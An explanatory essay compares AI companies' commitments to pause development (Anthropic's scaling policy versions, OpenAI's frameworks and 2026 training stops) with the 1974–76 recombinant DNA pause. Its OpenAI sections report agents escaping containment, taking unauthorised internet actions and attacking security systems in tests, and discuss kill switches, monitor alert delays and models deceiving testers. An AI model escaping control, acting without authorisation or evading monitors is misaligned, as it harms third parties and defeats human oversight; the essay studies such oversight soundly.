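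Anthropic's plans for itself differ most from its recommendations for the industry on AI that can automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. This would probably require meeting SL4, a security standard from the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, and public reports. These measures would not necessarily prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model.

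Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It weakened its promises about future safeguards, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any already in place. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the promises it still makes unilaterally.

The rewrite replaced part of the old obligation with disclosure. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". In *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. Outsiders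 may therefore learn that Anthropic considers a risk high and is going ahead anyway.

Four more versions followed in less than five months. In version 3.3, for example, Anthropic changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model now has to be able to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, a higher bar than "significantly help". But the weapon only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 required far greater damage.

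### When Anthropic must delay a model

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the current version when Anthropic updated its list of versions on 2 December. Appendix A sets out three scenarios, and Anthropic must delay in two of them. Both concern *highly capable* models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the speedup is likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the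 rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

**A clear lead.** This case applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its advice to the industry, that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation to delay also ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

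If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it can. The obligation does not apply if even one of these competitors has weak safeguards or keeps them secret.

If a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything. This promise isn't limited to highly capable models, so it could apply more often than the other two.

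None of the scenarios covers a close race in which at least one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic added that it may pause in circumstances the policy doesn't list, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company described this as mostly a clarification. It corrects the impression that Anthropic would pause only in the listed scenarios, but it adds little because it allows a pause without requiring one.

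### One model under both texts

Suppose tests during training show that a new Anthropic model could replace the company's entire research staff at a similar cost and could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen. Suppose also that Anthropic's security could not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model, and that its engineers need nine months to fix this. Finally, assume that the 2023 policy would have required security strong enough to prevent such a theft, although Anthropic had not yet defined that level of security. The table shows what each text would require.

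| Competitors | 2023 text | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Pause for nine months | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All those with such a model have strong safeguards | Pause for nine months | Delay until Anthropic matches their protection |
| One is close behind with weak safeguards | Pause for nine months | No required delay |

When Anthropic has a clear lead, the two texts agree at first. But if a competitor catches up after four months with its own dangerous model, version 3.4 lets Anthropic resume with five months of security work left. Anthropic could argue that resuming would add little marginal risk, but finishing the security work would still prevent the theft of its model.

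The close race is the most realistic case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy doesn't define "soon", but a few months would presumably count.

Anthropic could also have avoided a pause in that case under version 2.2 by using the exception in the footnote, but it would have had to declare that it was lowering its safeguards because of a competitor. Under the current text, it needs no exception, but it has to explain in the Risk Report how the comparison with competitors affected its decision if that comparison played a major role.

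If the model could help design the pathogen but couldn't replace the researchers, it would not count as "highly capable", and version 3.4 would require no delay even if Anthropic led by two years. The 2023 policy would still have required a pause, because any kind of dangerous ability could trigger one.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

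The post announcing the rewrite added three practical problems. First, the thresholds had proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, the US government had done less than Anthropic hoped, as politicians prioritized competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company may not be able to implement some future safeguards alone. RAND describes its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

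The difficulty with biology is a good reason to doubt fixed thresholds, but it doesn't by itself favour the new policy. Anthropic had dealt with the uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it judged the burden reasonable. The problem of impossible safeguards is more serious, because a company that cannot meet a standard would have to stay paused indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option, which outsiders would have found much harder to notice than the change it made.

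Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. The current policy reduces that incentive because crossing a threshold has milder consequences.

### The charge of a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, expected it to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He granted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

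The reply shows that Anthropic broke none of the policy's rules. It is less convincing as an answer to people who had relied on the promise. Anthropic announced a public commitment in the policy's first sentence and put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund observe that it did not correct those who took the commitment to be binding.

Williams and Freund, who assessed the rewrite for the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view of it and ended with a more positive one. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost the ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option because they think honesty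 about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow.

This argument depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who thought it might have paused would see a larger loss, and Williams and Freund describe that loss well. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that admits to an unacceptable risk while defending a release would not get the same reaction. They also list promises that Anthropic could easily have made on its own even after dropping the pause, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

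The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race itself. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes him as saying that the race might not have escalated if they "had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law". Williams and Freund similarly thought Anthropic's lobbying for regulation fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Amodei has since gone further, proposing US legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that would include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and limits on the speed at which AI improves itself.

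On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories include Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) reports that the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its reputation, but some want AI development to go faster, so a signature doesn't imply support for a pause.

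Amodei's essay restates the company's position, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". This promise applies regardless of what competitors do, but it depends on the company changing its mind about whether safe AI is possible, and no test result would force it to do so.

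### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. The reassignments therefore had a clearer end condition than most halt clauses do.

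On 10 November Anthropic announced that the threshold for automating AI research had been reached. In its securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold in July, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

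Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. Crossing it without those safeguards would have required Anthropic to pause unless it used its exception. Under version 3.4, the finding requires a delay only if Anthropic also has a clear lead or its competitors are all well protected.

Amodei's essay announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model anyway. The company put off *pretraining*, the first and longest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows human intentions and values. Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that any incident had caused it, so Anthropic seems to have used the discretion mentioned in version 3.1. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied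 by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any delay, though one morning's trading is limited evidence.

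Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the essay a welcome step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

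The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the 14-day wait, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much bigger. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the following weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were a sham. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they are better placed than either commenter to find out.

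## OpenAI's stopping rules and its pauses of 2026

Anthropic's policy can require a delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, while OpenAI's oldest promise of this kind applies when OpenAI is behind. In its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it worried that a race in the final stage would leave no time for safety precautions.

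Few companies have promised to help a rival win, but the condition that triggers OpenAI's promise is vague. The Charter's example of a typical condition is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which OpenAI would have to estimate for a competitor whose work it mostly cannot see. The promise applies only if the competitor is safety-conscious, and OpenAI would judge that too. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI would stop training models, stop selling them, or only share its research.

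In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its threshold for automating AI research had been reached, which would be a natural time to ask whether the condition in OpenAI's Charter is met. OpenAI could reply that it is just as close to AGI itself, or that Anthropic is unsafe, as its critics say. OpenAI has given no public sign of invoking the Charter's promise for anyone. In the three posts that explained its slowdown in August and September 2026, it relied on a later document, the Preparedness Framework, and did not mention the Charter.

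### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It set one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi liked this separation and argued that thresholds need a margin for error, because no team of testers can find everything that internet users will find after release.

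Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. Roughly, a *High* model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a *Critical* model could open new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

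The levels apply separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

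According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), the framework also commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at this level until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards adequate for a Critical model. Read literally, this allows development to resume once OpenAI has written down adequate standards, even if it has not yet met them. The separate requirement for safeguards during development partly closes that gap, but OpenAI judges whether those safeguards are sufficient.

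The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) linked the clause to commercial pressure, but noted OpenAI's assurance that it would not make such changes lightly and would keep its safeguards "more protective". The trigger is narrower than the one in Anthropic's old footnote, which also covered a competitor that was only about to pass a threshold. Outsiders can see a release, so they could at least check whether OpenAI had grounds to use the clause. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause in 2026, since its posts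 justify each restart by its own safeguards.

Fortune describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, although EU law requires leading developers to have a policy of this type. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements, so a company could conceivably break its own halt clause without breaking the law.

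### The stops from July to October

In 2026 OpenAI stopped parts of its work at least four times. The stops followed incidents in which AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing escaped their restricted environments and took unauthorised actions on the internet, including attacks on other organisations' systems. Two of the stops were also a response to the hacking ability of a new model called Astra.

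| Stop | What stopped | What continued | Did a published rule require it? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks from late July, announced on 18 August | Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Other research and customer products | No, on OpenAI's ratings at the time | Stronger research security and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Work on Astra that met them | Probably not, because OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical | Each job could resume once it met the requirements |
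| Until 28 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | Unclear | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models fell outside the stop | No | A repair, further security tests and a move to offline training |

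*Reinforcement learning* is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The model may run code or use other tools during this stage, so a developer can lose control of it before training ends. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader stop immediately after the July incident, when the company ceased running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff restored a limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", then checked each job before it resumed.

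OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). The company disclosed the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so nobody outside the company could have checked on it at the time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products had continued.

The framework did not clearly require this pause, because its triggers are levels of ability and OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. In July some AI safety experts told Fortune that the incident might mean a model had already crossed the company's red lines. If they were right, the halt clause should have applied then, but whether it did depended on OpenAI's own rating.

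### Whether the halt clause applied to Astra

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Wherever Astra acted as an agent, OpenAI also monitored its reasoning for signs of risky behaviour and could interrupt it.

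Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about the delay, and that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. But OpenAI was deciding how to continue with Astra, not whether to. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would eventually release the model.

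The halt clause applies to a model that has reached Critical. On 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached that level, so tightening security immediately was more cautious than a strict reading of the clause required. The response was also less drastic than the halt the clause prescribes, because OpenAI let compliant training and testing continue.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave Astra the company's first definite Critical rating. In tests by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. In the same post, OpenAI said its safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release.

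OpenAI therefore never rated Astra Critical while also saying that the model lacked adequate safeguards. During the 25 days between the two announcements, OpenAI only suspected that the model was Critical, and by the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards ready. This doesn't imply bad faith, since evaluations take time and it is sensible to add protection before the result is certain. But a company that decides both when to confirm a rating and when to declare its safeguards ready can develop a Critical model without its halting rule ever applying.

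The evidence for release came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, attempted such attacks in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. These large improvements were measured only in tests, and OpenAI added monitoring that could stop Astra during real use.

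OpenAI had restarted the larger reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI released Astra soon after the September post. It had planned to offer the model for advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, and later to more people who defend computer systems.

### Safety cases for training runs

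The September pause began after an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, and then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. An OpenAI employee whom Kahn quotes described the stop more broadly, as covering "all inference" for those models. OpenAI's conditions for restarting were to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and to test the system further by attacking it.

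OpenAI had already made a safety case for its training. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote in a report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The case also assumed that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed, OpenAI lost part of its argument for other runs too, so it stopped them even though nobody had reported an escape from every one. A capability threshold would not have stopped those runs, because the models had not suddenly become more capable. The episode also shows a weakness of safety cases, since OpenAI had started the run on a false assumption.

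On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

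*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines by 卜, explains how a run gets approval. The argument for the run has to cover how training makes misbehaviour less likely, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model. Another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

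An approved run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Staff must also have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if they discover something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The leader responsible for a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI planned to include this in performance reviews.

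These rules are much more specific than the halt clause in the Preparedness Framework. They apply before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, and one reviewer's objection is enough to prevent a run. But the veto belongs to OpenAI's own executives, who may want the next model as much as the training team does. OpenAI was only beginning to apply the guidelines and expected to revise them.

The guidelines were part of a larger revision. In August OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together, and in September it said it was working on a framework to codify its training practices. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework already covered the development of Critical models, but the summer's incidents had shown that a model could cause harm during training without being officially rated Critical. A rule based on the strength of the containment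 would cover that case.

### The reviews and halt order of November

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access cut off. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. At the review before internal use, OpenAI can keep a model from its own staff. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

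Someone also has to be able to stop a job on demand. OpenAI's kill switch failed during the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and if Control Room itself fails, the models stop.

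The 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to intervene. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under those targets, about an hour could pass before anyone ordered a halt. The rule still puts the burden of proof in the right place, because staff who are still unsure have to pause the activity.

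Control Room lets staff stop one dangerous job without shutting down everything around it. OpenAI still relies on the safety case and the people who review it to decide whether to start a run and how long a pause should last.

### Cost and brevity

OpenAI has not published what its pauses cost. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. That is a substantial continuing expense for a company short of chips. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also described the pause in training and testing as a competitive disadvantage in its late-November call for limits shared by all developers.

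The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop. OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to agree, and in September it stopped nearly everything involving its most capable models. However, the two general pauses in training lasted only about 25 days in total, which is a small part of a lead of a few months. Much other work continued during the first pause, and the company kept selling its existing products. OpenAI might lose customers, staff and investors if it paused for a year, and the 2026 pauses don't show whether it would accept that.

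Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". That description fits the August measures well but the September stop less so, because OpenAI did stop for a time, though it intended from the beginning to restart.

OpenAI has an argument for keeping such stops short. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the need for defences against other AI the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, so a long pause could slow its work on safeguards too. But the agents that escaped in 2026 were OpenAI's own, and training more capable ones before it could contain them would have added to the danger. Pachocki also warned against using defence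 as an excuse for recklessness.

The pauses were also short because engineers knew roughly what to repair. They could isolate a network, close a gap or add a monitor, and then test whether the fix worked. A model that had learned to deceive its testers would be harder to deal with, since passing more tests might not show that the problem was gone. OpenAI would then have to choose between leaving the model on hold indefinitely and accepting weaker evidence, and its published rules don't specify how long it would wait.

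OpenAI may have resumed too soon in August, even with a known repair. Kahn concluded that the fixes after the July attack were not enough, because another agent escaped on 20 September, 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, questions how quickly the company resumed work on the same models after only partial repairs. It argues that OpenAI had made commitments to state attorneys general about this type of decision.

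## The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists throughout the world to stop two kinds of experiment that nobody had shown to be dangerous. They could not enforce the request, but the pause held for seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, by contrast, each company stopped only its own work.

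### What alarmed the scientists

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources that scientists have joined in a test tube. In a typical experiment, a scientist uses an enzyme to cut open plasmids, which are small loops of DNA from a bacterium. The scientist also cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. The cut ends stick together, so some loops close with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientist then puts the loops into living bacteria, which copy the frog DNA whenever they divide. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the foreign DNA usually amounts to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own.

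Researchers usually put recombinant DNA into *Escherichia coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. An altered strain might therefore infect a laboratory worker and spread a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance. Laboratories were also careless by later standards. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes researchers handling viruses on open tables and sucking cultures by mouth into pipettes plugged with cotton. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules on recombinant DNA.

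Scientists first held back on a single project. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his group considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn. The postponement became indefinite when a co-worker left in 1972.

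Berg's decision didn't bind anyone else, and the technique soon became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work.

### The letter of July 1974

Berg's group published its request in *Science* as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). The signatories included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The group asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a toxin gene or a form of antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

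The pause covered all experiments of these two types, even small ones in good laboratories, but not the rest of the field. The signatories asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to a plasmid. They also asked NIH to form a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause might end some worthwhile experiments. But the pause was easy to apply, because a scientist could tell from the plan of an experiment whether it was covered, without waiting for a test result. The condition for ending the pause was less precise. It would last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions", but everyone could expect a decision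 by the date of the promised meeting.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his ongoing experiments of the first type and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson objected. The version in *Nature* had dropped a word, which made it look as if the signatories wanted to ban his long-standing research, and he complained that they could have been less pompous. Scientists still "universally observed" the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The signatories had arranged no inspections, so nobody can rule out a secret breach.

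### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on the condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

Fredrickson describes a quarrelsome meeting. When one working group presented a long list of precautions, Watson called for an end to the pause without restrictions of that kind. Maxine Singer, a molecular biologist at NIH, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, asked whether anybody believed the work carried no hazard. He also championed *biological containment*, the use of bacteria and plasmids that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Participants could then reduce the danger through the design of each experiment instead of waiting for better measurements of it.

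On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about liability and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. According to Fredrickson, this strengthened their resolve to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for a statement that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the full set of conclusions, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen opposed them because he had not seen the final wording.

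The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended matching the effectiveness of containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment, from one where staff wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench to one where they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The letter had stopped experiments with animal viruses, but most could now go ahead at the third level with weakened bacteria.

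Three groups of experiments remained on hold: those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those using toxin genes, and those growing more than ten litres of culture that might make harmful products. The organisers said scientists should not do these with the containment "presently available", which left open the possibility of allowing them later.

### The guidelines of June 1976

The day after the Asilomar conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted its provisional conclusions as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976 and said in its announcement that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (National Institutes of Health, 1976).

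The guidelines combined two scales, which Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. P1 to P4 described the laboratory, from ordinary good practice to an isolated facility. EK1 to EK3 described the bacterium and the plasmid or virus that carried the new DNA into it. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, EK2 was a version that laboratory tests had shown to be much less able to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was an EK2 version that had also passed tests in animals. The table gives the requirements for putting an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*. The entries for animals apply to adult tissue, and the entries for all permitted organisms apply only if the organism is not known to make a dangerous toxin.

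| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Bacterium and carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Least hazardous bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants that carry no disease | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 with EK3 | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |
| Dangerous pathogens, such as Lassa virus | Forbidden | Forbidden |

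Researchers could drop one level on either scale if they purified a piece of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes. But a high level could stop work that the guidelines nominally allowed. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so researchers could do the primate experiments only in the few P4 laboratories.

NIH forbade six classes of experiment. Three were the groups from Asilomar, and the other three were making plant diseases more harmful, spreading drug resistance that could make a medicine less useful, and releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA. Singer acknowledges that P4 and strong biological containment might essentially have contained such organisms, but NIH considered the consequences of a failure too serious. British officials wrote their own guidelines and did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

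Following the rules was a condition of NIH funding. Applicants for NIH grants had to estimate the hazard and describe their containment, a committee at their university certified the facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked the applicant's judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the original guidelines covered only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees, but private companies did not have to follow them.
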